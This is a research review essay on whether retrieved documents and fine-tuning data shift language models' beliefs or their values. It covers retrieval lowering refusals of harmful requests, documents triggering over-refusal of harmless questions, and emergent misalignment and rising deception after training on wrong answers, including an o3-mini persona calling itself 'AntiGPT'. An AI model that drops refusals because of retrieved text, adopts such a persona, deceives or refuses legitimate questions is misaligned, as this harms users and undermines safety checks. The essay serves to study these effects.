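A model can reach the same stance in different ways, like the two legislators who both left the minimum wage alone. Documents may change its estimate of what a policy would do, or they may change its values, meaning how much weight it gives to results such as safety or liberty.

Suppose a city is deciding whether to install facial-recognition cameras. They might prevent many assaults, which would be worth 10 points of safety, or they might prevent none. Either way, constant surveillance would cost residents 4 points of liberty. Let $p$ be the probability that the cameras work, and let $\lambda$ be the weight of a point of safety relative to a point of liberty. The expected utility of installing them is

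$$V_{\text{cameras}} = 10\lambda p - 4.$$

A model that starts with $p = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 1$ gets $3 - 4 = -1$ and opposes the cameras. It then retrieves a study of similar cameras in other cities, which raises $p$ to 0.6. The result becomes $6 - 4 = 2$, so the model supports the cameras, although its values haven't changed.

Suppose the model had instead retrieved an assault victim's vivid account, which contained no evidence about cameras but doubled the weight of safety. With $p = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 2$, the result is again $10 \times 2 \times 0.3 - 4 = 2$, so the model takes the same stance equally strongly. Because the formula depends only on the product $\lambda p$, we can't tell from the model's answer about the cameras which quantity changed.

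Asking about a different policy could reveal it, such as a night-time curfew that is certain to prevent the same assaults but reduces liberty by 15 points. The curfew's value is $10\lambda - 15$, which doesn't depend on $p$. The model that read the study gets −5 and rejects the curfew, while the model that read the victim's account gets +5 and supports it.

A third possibility is that the model repeats the position in its documents without any change to its probabilities or weights. The prompts in several of these experiments make this likely. The table shows how the explanations differ.

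| What the document changed | Probability that cameras work | Weight of safety | Cameras | Curfew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 1 | Oppose | Oppose |
| Estimated consequences | 0.6 | 1 | Support | Oppose |
| Weight of safety | 0.3 | 2 | Support | Support |
| Only the stated position | 0.3 | 1 | Support | Oppose |

None of the experiments on retrieved arguments separates these explanations. Llama's reversal on the Affordable Care Act could easily be a change of belief, since the question was about the law's effects. Its answers about, say, the death penalty would depend more on the weight given to different values, but also partly on facts, such as whether executions deter murder.

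*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) provides better evidence that text can change how much weight a model gives to different considerations. The researchers gave 22 models dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to prevent harm, then altered the descriptions while keeping the available actions and main outcomes the same. Some versions described the victims' suffering vividly, and others replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family. Most models became about 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose to break the rule, which a change in estimated consequences would not easily explain. Another set of versions spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule and had the largest average effect, but a change in estimated consequences could explain more of that effect. The researchers edited the dilemmas rather than adding documents,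 but a retrieved news story could supply the same emotional detail.

### Measuring probabilities and weights separately

An experimenter could test the camera example by giving a model the same retrieved documents in three separate conversations. In the first, the model estimates the probability that the cameras would reduce assaults. In the second, it chooses between two outcomes described as certain, such as 100 fewer assaults a year with surveillance on every street, or no change in assaults or surveillance. The experimenter varies the number of assaults prevented until the model is equally likely to choose either outcome, which shows how much weight it gives safety relative to liberty. *Utility Engineering* (2025) also uses choices between outcomes to estimate a model's utilities. In the third conversation, the model decides whether the city should install the cameras.

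The documents would need to differ in content. One could report the cameras' measured effects without recommending anything, another could describe an assault without mentioning cameras, and a third could assert, without giving reasons, that the city should install cameras. An unrelated document of similar length would show whether extra text alone changes the answers, and matching documents for the other side would show whether the effects are symmetrical.

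If both quantities change, logarithms divide the total between them:

$$\log\frac{\lambda_1 p_1}{\lambda_0 p_0} = \log\frac{p_1}{p_0} + \log\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0}.$$

Suppose the model's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.45 and the weight it gives to safety rises from 1 to 1.33. Their product doubles, and on a log scale the change in probability accounts for $\log 1.5 / \log 2$, or about 58 per cent, of the shift. If the model's actual decision differs from the one that the measured probability and weight imply, the model may only be repeating the retrieved documents.

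Asking the model why it changed its mind would be less reliable. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between policies that differed in effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation, and ran similar tests with drugs and software. Overall, the attribute a model named as most important matched the one that best explained its choice only 61 per cent of the time.

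Stated probabilities also need checking, because they can leave out information that a model's decisions reflect. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, reason that if a stated probability captures everything a model believes about a patient's illness, the model's decision should give no further clue to whether the patient is ill. In their tests the decisions did give further clues, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

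The same group has run the closest existing experiment, also on medical diagnosis. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 estimated the probability of a disease and separately chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers inferred from these answers how heavily each model's choices penalized a missed diagnosis, a false alarm and a deferral.

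The researchers then added the correct probability to the prompt. If this had changed only the models' beliefs, the new probabilities and the old costs together should have predicted how much the decisions improved. Those predictions correlated with the actual improvements at −0.26, compared with 0.75 when the researchers let the costs change too. The models now acted as though deferring a decision had a higher cost, although the prompt had given them only a probability.

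This result suggests that even purely factual text can change the weights a model appears to use. Some of the improvement in fit was inevitable, because the researchers estimated the new costs from the same decisions they were trying to explain. The inferred costs also describe behaviour in only one kind of task and may not reflect a lasting preference. Even so, the experiment shows that researchers cannot assume purely factual text does not change the weights.

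### Should a model respond to arguments?

Triedman and Shmatikov take no position on whether models should be open to arguments, though they named their benchmark after John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* defends listening to dissenting views. There is a good case for openness. If the model that read the study of cameras had still opposed them, it would have been ignoring the evidence or acting against its own values.

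A model's original stance also has no special authority. Without any arguments, Llama 3.1 8B always answered that the US penny should stay in circulation, while Claude Opus 4 almost never did. It would be odd to protect both stances from opposing arguments. Even a change in how much weight a model gives to a value can be reasonable. People sometimes realise that they have undervalued liberty after reading what it is like to live under constant surveillance, and an assistant that could not consider such an account would give poor advice about cameras.

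This defence works only if a model responds to the quality of the arguments and allows for how they were selected. ProCon publishes arguments for both sides of every issue, so finding several for one side says little about which side is stronger. A careful reader who saw only the case for removing statues would wonder what the opponents had to say. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead went from an even split to near unanimity for whichever side its documents supported, so whoever selects the documents has a great deal of control over its stance.

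Models may also respond to who makes an argument. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones. The user's political orientation still made a difference when the researchers varied it independently of the position the user defended. A model that judged arguments only on their merits would respond the same way to an argument whoever made it. An experimenter could test this directly by giving a model strong and weak arguments for the same position, attributing each to sources on the left and the right, and comparing how far the model's stance moves.

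## How retrieval changes refusals and social bias

Claude Opus 4 almost stopped refusing to take sides in political debates when its prompt included arguments. A similar effect would be more serious if it extended to harmful requests, which developers train models to refuse. Retrieval doesn't change the trained weights. If it affected only facts, an assistant would refuse to help an employer hide illegal underpayment from inspectors whether or not it had just read several pages about wage law.

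### Five models with and without search

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, measured how retrieval affects both accuracy and refusals. They tested small versions of Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each model answered without retrieval, then as an agent that could search Wikipedia, and then as one that could search the open web. The agents decided when to search and what to search for.

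Retrieval improved Llama's answers to factual questions, which an evaluator model graded from 1 to 5. On questions about Wikipedia, the average score rose from 2.15 ± 0.21 without retrieval to 2.95 ± 0.19 with it (the margins are 95 per cent confidence intervals). On questions about the wider web, it rose from 3.30 ± 0.21 to 3.68 ± 0.17. The paper reports these scores only for Llama.

With retrieval, models also refused less often in all 60 combinations of model, test and agent. The researchers used two tests of harmful requests, two tests of social bias, one Wikipedia agent and two web agents. The table shows the percentage of XSTest's 200 unsafe requests that each model refused. Both agents in the table use the same software, and the "with reminder" columns add safety instructions.

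| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, with reminder | Web | Web, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 96 ± 3 | 68 ± 9 | 84 ± 7 | 55 ± 9 | 77 ± 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98 ± 2 | 86 ± 5 | 97 ± 3 | 88 ± 5 | 87 ± 5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98 ± 2 | 79 ± 7 | 83 ± 7 | 78 ± 8 | 93 ± 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 ± 4 | 81 ± 8 | 87 ± 7 | 79 ± 9 | 78 ± 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96 ± 3 | 85 ± 6 | 76 ± 7 | 89 ± 5 | 94 ± 4 |

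On this test, most of the decline in refusals came when models gained access to Wikipedia. Moving from Wikipedia to the open web clearly lowered refusals only in Qwen. Yu and colleagues, however, describe a steady decline as access to information widens.

The reminders told the agents to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check their answers afterwards. With the reminders, Llama's refusals recovered almost completely when it used Wikipedia but not at all when it used the web. GPT-4o mini refused less often with the reminders than without them when it used Wikipedia, but more often when it used the web.

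The effect was weak on some tests. On one bias test, GPT-4o mini refused 65 ± 6 per cent of requests without retrieval and 56 to 58 per cent with it, and the intervals overlap. Fewer refusals did not always mean more harmful answers. The evaluator scored the safety of each reply from 1 to 5, and Llama's average on XSTest fell only slightly with web search, from 4.96 ± 0.06 to 4.88 ± 0.12. On SafeArena, a set of 250 harmful tasks, Qwen's score fell much further, from 4.82 ± 0.11 to 3.75 ± 0.28.

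Retrieval reduced refusals less in larger models. When the models retrieved text from Wikipedia, refusals on SafeArena fell from 82 to 24 per cent in a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, and from 91 to 70 per cent in one with 27 billion. On XSTest, refusals fell by 31 percentage points in the smaller model and 6 in the larger. Today's leading models are far larger than any of these, so the figures for small models probably overstate the problem in the assistants most people use.

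### Does retrieval make models more biased?

Every model scored worse on both bias tests with retrieval. On the first test, where 5 is the least biased score, Gemma's average fell from 4.83 ± 0.08 to 2.22 ± 0.21 with Wikipedia, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 4.28 ± 0.14 to 3.54 ± 0.19. GPT-4o mini's drop on the second test was smaller, from 3.33 ± 0.19 to 3.02 ± 0.19.

These scores are hard to interpret because of how Yu and colleagues adapted the first test, BBQ. The original describes a scene, such as a man and a woman arriving late for a meeting, and asks which of them is the secretary. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. Because a search would not find pages about an invented scene, they shortened the question to "Are men or women more likely to be secretaries?" Employment statistics can answer that question, so a model that retrieves and reports them may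 lose points for repeating a stereotype even though it has become more accurate. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in one example, where Llama used Wikipedia to answer a question about domestic violence and stressed that most victims are women. They describe the answer as statistically supported but potentially stereotyping.

Other studies did not include the facts in the question and reached different conclusions about retrieval and bias. In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) reported that even documents screened for bias made answers more biased, because the models said "I do not know" less often. In *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, Parihar and Cheng (2026) found that retrieval reduced bias overall. They gave Llama 3 8B passages from Wikipedia or the general web and measured its preference for stereotyped over anti-stereotyped wording. Bias fell in nine of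 ten categories, including race, gender and religion, and rose for socio-economic status. The overall score dropped from 2.72 to about 2.3.

The content of the retrieved documents explains much of the disagreement. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) built collections of sentences that expressed stereotypes, reversed them or mixed the two. They tested models on the original BBQ scenes and scored bias as the percentage of answers that matched the stereotype minus the percentage that went against it. For gender, Llama 3 8B scored 5.7 without retrieval, 14.7 with stereotyped sentences, 6.8 with the mixture and 0.7 with reversed stereotypes. Stereotyped sentences raised the score in all 16 models, and reversed ones lowered it in 13. The documents had much less influence when the scene itself made the answer clear.

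Ordinary web pages seldom consist of bare stereotypes, so Parihar and Cheng's result may be closer to what users experience. But the result reverses when the model reasons step by step before answering, as most leading models now do. With such reasoning, the overall score rose from 2.77 without retrieval to between 3.4 and 3.5 with it. Retrieval can therefore raise or lower social bias, depending on the slant of the documents and whether the model reasons before answering.

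### Harmless documents

Models may refuse less often with retrieval because searches turn up dangerous material. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested this with 5,592 harmful questions and 11 models. For each question they retrieved five paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a classifier judged whether the model's reply was safe. Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe replies rose from 0.3 per cent without retrieval to 9.2 per cent with it. The rate changed markedly for eight of the 11 models.

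They then sorted the retrieved paragraphs. Only 5.3 per cent of the sets contained a harmful answer to the question. With those sets, Llama gave unsafe replies 31.5 per cent of the time, but with the harmless sets it still did so 7.9 per cent of the time. Because harmless sets were so much more common, they accounted for most of the total:

$$\frac{0.947 \times 7.9}{0.947 \times 7.9 + 0.053 \times 31.5} \approx 0.82.$$

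About 82 per cent of Llama's unsafe replies therefore followed documents that the researchers had classed as harmless. A single document was enough to change the models' behaviour. An and colleagues read a sample of these unsafe replies and found that the model sometimes used innocent material for a harmful purpose. Sometimes it also added dangerous details from its own weights, despite instructions to use only the documents. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found that even relevant pages warning against a harmful act raised compliance with harmful requests on average, though much less in most closed models. The effect vanished when the pages were off-topic.

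Some of the documents classed as harmless may not have been, because a set counted as unsafe only if two automated judges agreed. The results also depend on how an unsafe reply is defined. The questions included requests for legal and financial advice, which the safety policy behind the test prohibits. An and colleagues note that answering a legal question might be acceptable if the documents were legal statutes. In that case, being more willing to answer is a reasonable response to better evidence, as a change of stance can be.

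### Are the measurements reliable?

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, controlled the documents more tightly. They wrote 346 harmful questions whose answers appear on Wikipedia and gave each question to five open models under four conditions: with no documents, with a document containing at least part of the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random documents on harmless subjects. The table shows the percentage of replies that supplied the harmful information.

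| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Three automated judges also decided by majority vote whether each reply was unsafe. Every model gave unsafe replies most often when a document contained the answer. When the documents were on topic but didn't contain the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave unsafe replies at about their original rate or below it, while Phi-4 was slightly above its original rate and Qwen was well above.

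This partly contradicts An and colleagues, who found a large effect from harmless documents in most models. The two studies tested different models and classified documents differently. Indira Saravanan and Fraser kept a question only if an audit found that the on-topic documents did not even partly answer it, and they excluded legal and medical advice. Some of the harmless sets in the earlier study may have contained partial answers that its judges missed.

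The judges are a weak point in all this research. Two of the three judges agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but the third agreed with them at only 0.47 and 0.48. On questions about cyberattacks, one judge rated 24 per cent of replies unsafe and another 4 per cent. An and colleagues used a single classifier for replies, so the exact size of their effect is uncertain. The direction is more certain, because the broad pattern across the four conditions was similar whichever judge the later study used. Yu and colleagues checked their evaluator against people on samples of 50 replies and found closer agreement, at 0.79 for refusals.

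A further problem with refusal rates is that a model can give two reasons for declining: the request is dangerous, or the documents do not contain the answer. Without documents, Phi-4 refused one question on the ground that it encouraged harm. With random documents about gardening, it refused only on the ground that the documents did not cover the subject. Across the five models, refusals for lack of information generally became more common as the documents became less relevant. If Yu and colleagues' evaluator counted these replies as refusals, refusals on the ground of harm may have fallen more than the refusal rates show.

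The same confusion can make a model look safe. In An and colleagues' study, Gemma 7B produced fewer unsafe replies when given harmless documents than when given none. But it also refused 22 per cent of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, which means that much of its apparent caution was a failure to find the answer.

### Refusing harmless questions

Retrieved text can also make models refuse harmless questions. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, asked models harmless questions about fields such as medicine, law and chemistry, and varied how many of the accompanying passages were harmful. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4 per cent of the questions, while Qwen1.5 7B refused 4.7 per cent. Llama refused more often as the number of harmful passages rose, and harmless passages alone had little effect.

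In this case a retrieved passage triggers the trained caution even though the user asked a harmless question. A payroll clerk who asks how to record overtime might get no answer because the search also returned a guide to falsifying records. The researchers did not test the models without passages, so the rates do not show exactly how many refusals retrieval caused. Some replies may also reflect the instruction to use only the passages, which would leave little to say when most passages were harmful and irrelevant.

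Retrieval can therefore push refusals in either direction. Yu and colleagues found that it had no clear effect on the safety of Llama's replies to 250 harmless requests, but they did not report whether the model refused more of those requests with retrieval.

### Why refusals fall

Three explanations fit parts of this evidence. Documents may supply information that the model lacked. The model may focus on answering from the documents instead of assessing whether it should answer. Or safety training may have included too few examples with documents for the model to learn to refuse when given them.

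The probability of a harmful answer has two factors:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{tries to answer}) \times P(\text{has the information} \mid \text{tries}).$$

Suppose an assistant tries to answer 40 per cent of harmful questions but knows the answer to only half of those, so it gives a harmful answer 20 per cent of the time. A document containing the answer could double that rate without making the assistant more willing to help. The results of RAG-Safety-Bench support this explanation, because harmful answers peak sharply when the document contains the answer. For Gemma, the added information could explain the whole rise only if the model had already been trying to answer about 75 per cent of the questions without documents.

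Missing information cannot explain why models refuse less often, however, since refusals depend on the first factor. This explanation also fits poorly with the details that models added from their own weights. Yu and colleagues tested it more directly by improving Llama's search. The share of relevant documents Llama found on a separate fact-checking test rose from 17 to 50 per cent, but its refusals did not fall further. Most of the drop in refusals had already occurred with one retrieved document.

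That control supports the idea that the task displaces the safety judgment. Instructions to search, read and summarise lead the model to focus on whether the documents contain an answer. In the gardening example, the model no longer gave the danger of the request as its reason for refusing. The partial recovery under safety reminders also supports this idea, since a reminder adds no information about the subject.

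The results with on-topic documents seem to count against displacement. RAG-Safety-Bench used the same instruction to rely on the documents in all three document conditions, but in most models harmful answers rose substantially only when the documents contained the answer. This also shows that a long prompt does not by itself make a model unsafe. However, a model that has become less cautious and follows the instruction will still produce nothing harmful if the documents contain nothing harmful, so counting harmful answers would miss the change. Yu and colleagues also did not separate the effect of the documents from that of the agent's instructions. An experiment could do so by testing each without the other and counting only refusals based on the request itself.

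### A gap in training

Displacement may itself result from how developers train models to refuse. Safety training that uses questions alone teaches a model how likely it should be to refuse a question when the prompt contains no documents. It does not directly determine how likely the model is to refuse the same question when documents are included. The model might refuse the employer's request when it appears alone but answer it after three pages of wage law, simply because no training example combined the two. An and colleagues suggest a mismatch of this kind.

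If they are right, the cross-effect is a gap in training and does not prove that facts and values are inseparable. If the two were inseparable, a model could not use documents well without becoming less cautious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the best counterexample. Of the 11 models An and colleagues tested, it was the most accurate at answering harmless questions from documents, at 77.8 per cent. Its rate of unsafe replies to harmful questions rose only from 0.3 per cent without retrieval to 0.7 per cent with harmless documents, while GPT-4o's rose from 3.6 to 11.4 per cent with the same documents. RAG-Safety-Bench found that models which used documents better on harmless questions tended to give out less of the harmful information a document contained, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

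These comparisons show that a model can combine accurate retrieval with stable refusals, but they do not establish what made Claude more robust, because the models differ in many ways besides their safety training. A stronger test is to change the training of a single model, as Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) did in *SafeSearch*. They included search in safety training and cut a 7-billion-parameter agent's harmful output by over 90 per cent, while its accuracy stayed close to that of an agent trained only to answer correctly.

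## How training on true or false statements changes values

Developers also train models directly on facts, for example by rewarding correct answers or by continuing training on new documents. If accuracy and values can be trained separately, teaching a model to prefer true statements about chemistry should not affect its position on the minimum wage. Teaching it false statements about chemistry should make it less accurate about chemistry without changing its conduct.

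### Reward models trained only on truth

Earlier research had found that pretrained models leaned somewhat to the right and moved left after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data usually rewarded helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so it was unclear which caused the shift. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) isolated truthfulness by training reward models on four datasets of true and false statements. The reward models were built from pretrained Pythia models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Three of the datasets were existing tests: TruthfulQA, FEVER (facts from Wikipedia) and SciQ (science). GPT-4 and Gemini wrote the fourth, a set of 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods.

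The trained models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement supports equal rights for LGBTQ+ people and the right-leaning one limits marriage to a man and a woman. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap was usually larger in larger models.

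The political lean appeared even though Fulay and colleagues removed political content from the truth datasets before training. A keyword search, followed by manual checking, had found such content in about 2 per cent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 per cent of the other datasets, including 35 science questions about climate change.

Style could also have caused the models' left lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain more words like "not", a model that learns to penalize such words will lean left without learning anything about truth. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier that only counts runs of up to three words. On the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, it leaned much as the larger models did, so style may explain that result. On the other three datasets, its scores had no clear relationship to the larger models' scores. The test covers only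 wording, so a subtler quality such as an academic tone could still link a statement's truth to its political leaning.

The lean also varied by topic. Each number in the table is the regression's baseline plus its adjustment for that topic. A negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher. "Ordinary" reward models are public ones trained on human preferences.

| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Truth-trained reward models |
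|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Minimum wage | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |

The signs of the reward gaps are more informative than their sizes, because rewards have no common unit. In the formula for the best policy, the reward appears only as $r/\beta$, so multiplying every reward and $\beta$ by ten leaves the trained model unchanged. A reward model with widely spread scores will show large gaps on every topic. Dividing each gap by the spread of that model's scores would help, but the ordinary models also differ from the Pythia models in their pretraining, size and amount of training data. The gaps therefore don't establish that preference data causes about ten times as much political lean as truth data.

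Fulay and colleagues tested only reward models, so their experiment does not show how much an assistant trained with those rewards would change its replies. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated it directly, but some related findings are consistent with theirs. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) compared popular language models with German parties using the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting-advice quiz, and found that larger models leaned further left. Those were finished models, so truth training may not be the cause. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) analysed 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that measures of political bias are often unstable, although models trained to follow instructions generally leaned further left. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) points to a different source, the pretrained model from which a reward model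 starts.

### Factual claims or a political identity?

One possible explanation for the result is that political statements contain factual claims. "Raise the minimum wage, because it lifts families out of poverty" combines a policy recommendation with a prediction. A reward model that has learned to recognise true claims might score the statement higher because it classifies the prediction as true. The political lean would then be a by-product of accuracy, much as a model can reasonably change its stance when given good evidence.

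If this were the whole explanation, the gap should be widest where the facts are clearest. But the gap was less than a third as wide on climate change as on labour unions, although removing climate questions from the training data may have narrowed it. The models also favoured the left-leaning side on LGBTQ+ rights, where the disagreement is mostly about values.

The other possible explanation is that the model associates truthfulness with a kind of writer. If careful factual writing in the pretraining data tends to come from people with left-leaning views, a model that learns to reward truthful statements may also come to reward left-leaning ones. This would explain a left lean on questions of value, and larger models might show it more because they have learned more such associations. The reversals on taxation and the death penalty are evidence against a single political identity, since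 a consistently left-leaning character would also oppose the death penalty.

The composition of the training data gives this reading some support. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones, depending on the dataset. But prevalence alone does not connect politics with truth. If three quarters of both careful and careless political writing leaned left, a model that learned to reward care would have no reason to favour the left. Prevalence could matter indirectly if the model partly learns to reward familiar statements, because true statements and common opinions both resemble text it has seen often.

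A better test would use pairs in which the accurate claim supports the right-leaning position. A model that responds to facts should then lean right, while one that has learned a political identity should still lean left. Swapping the true and false labels would also help, because the swap should reverse the lean if truth training causes it, but not if it comes from pretraining.

### Wrong advice and broad misconduct

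As described earlier, training on insecure code can make a model praise dictators, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on wrong information can do the same. This is a more dramatic test of the idea that a model picks up a writer's character along with the writer's facts.

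Researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance, car maintenance, science and mathematics, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave each copy 44 prompts chosen to bring out bad behaviour. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

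Training on wrong answers in each field made the model broadly misaligned, to a similar degree, while training on correct answers in the same fields did not, so neither fine-tuning itself nor the choice of subject can explain the effect. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, partly because the grader set aside absurd or satirical replies, which were more common after training on obvious errors. The results for correct answers are reassuring about accurate data, but the tests measured malice and would not have detected a political lean like the one in the truth-trained reward models.

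The result also appears outside OpenAI's models. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95 per cent of the time, but after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave many misaligned ones. The misaligned answers were most frequent on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the training data, but also appeared on questions about the model's outlook and everyday relationships.

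Rewarding a model for inaccurate answers can make it misaligned even when it has no hostile text to copy. Copying was a possible explanation for the OpenAI result, because a model instructed to give wrong answers may leave traces of a hostile attitude in its text, which a second model could learn by imitation. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI's o3-mini wrote its own answers and a grader rewarded inaccurate ones. The model received only a score, yet it still became misaligned in several fields.

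### False answers with nothing harmful in them

Most of this advice was harmful as well as false. Some of the obviously wrong medical answers told people never to see a doctor, so training on them also trained the model to endanger users. To isolate the effect of falsehood, researchers need wrong answers that are harmless. Wang and colleagues' mathematics data is a partial example, and *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) is built around such answers.

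The researchers used school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. A model wrote wrong answers and then rewrote them three times, making them worse each time. Another model rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels of severity. For one mathematics problem whose answer is 108, a mildly wrong answer has correct working but ends with 110. A severely wrong answer uses 10 per cent instead of 90 per cent and doubles a number that should be halved.

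The researchers then fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.6-27B on each level. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent with the mildest errors to over 60 per cent with the worst, while the model lost little general ability. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became, with correlations above 0.8 on the standard questions. Training on false statements can therefore change a model's behaviour even when the statements contain no harmful advice.

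After training, the model gave wrong answers when it wrote freely, but its multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the right ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this conflict causes the misalignment. A model is behaving like a liar if it asserts something it still represents as false, but is only mistaken if it now represents the falsehood as true.

Researchers tested the idea by changing one fact at a time. For each of 12 facts, such as the result of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, they made two sets of false answers. The first came from a model instructed to answer incorrectly and never admit it. The second came from a model given a coherent account of a world in which, for example, Britain had voted to remain. The researchers removed the instructions before training, so both sets simply asserted the same falsehood. Training on the first set caused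 more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on that set, misalignment had a close positive correlation with how strongly the model still represented the truth, apart from one outlier about Pluto.

A safety filter flagged at most about 2 per cent of the answers in any of these datasets, compared with 76 per cent of a set of bad medical advice, so hidden harmful content is an unlikely cause. Traces of the instructions are harder to exclude, because a classifier that only counted words could usually tell the two sets apart, though it did little better than chance on a fact it had not seen. The study also measured how much of the belief survived training but did not control it, so something else about the first set may have both preserved the belief and caused the misconduct.

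The size of the effect depends heavily on the model, the training and the test. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct. Wrong mathematics produced a rate of 0.00 on the eight standard questions, compared with the 60 per cent in Qwen3.6-27B, but their learning rate was a fifth as high and they used different models and wrong solutions. Yet deception rose by 0.31 of the maximum possible increase. For example, a model that was deceptive in 60 per cent of cases before training would become deceptive in $0.6 + 0.31 \times 0.4$, or about 72 per cent.

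An increase in a model's deception is weaker evidence that its values changed than an increase in its praise of crime. A model trained to state wrong sums may also state falsehoods about other subjects, but this need not affect what it approves of. One recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed on any dataset. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method reached too little of the model's unusual architecture, so the result may not show real resistance to the training.

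### Evidence for the persona explanation

The persona explanation treats wrong answers like the insecure code discussed earlier. Training on them would strengthen whichever of the model's characters are likely to give such answers. The worst errors might do this most, because an answer that a knowledgeable writer could not believe is stronger evidence about the writer's motives. Suppose one writer in 100 is a deliberate deceiver. If honest writers give last year's minimum wage instead of this year's 10 per cent of the time and deceivers do so 30 per cent of the time, that mistake triples the odds that the writer is a deceiver, but raises the probability only to about 3 per cent. If honest writers put the wage at 900 dollars once in 10,000 answers and deceivers once in 100, that figure multiplies the odds by 100 and raises the probability to about 50 per cent.

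Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on wrong answers, then amplified each one to see its effect. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona", responds mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned copies behave better. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

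Several of the other influential features concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Amplifying the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas amplifying a feature for satire increased factual errors. So some features affect either accuracy or conduct without affecting the other, even in a network where false statements and bad conduct rise together.

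A more direct sign came from o3-mini, whose written reasoning sometimes referred to playing a "bad boy" or an "AntiGPT" after it had been rewarded for wrong answers. Vetter and colleagues found that in open models, harmful training also weakens features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, and adjusting single features can return a misaligned model almost to its original behaviour.

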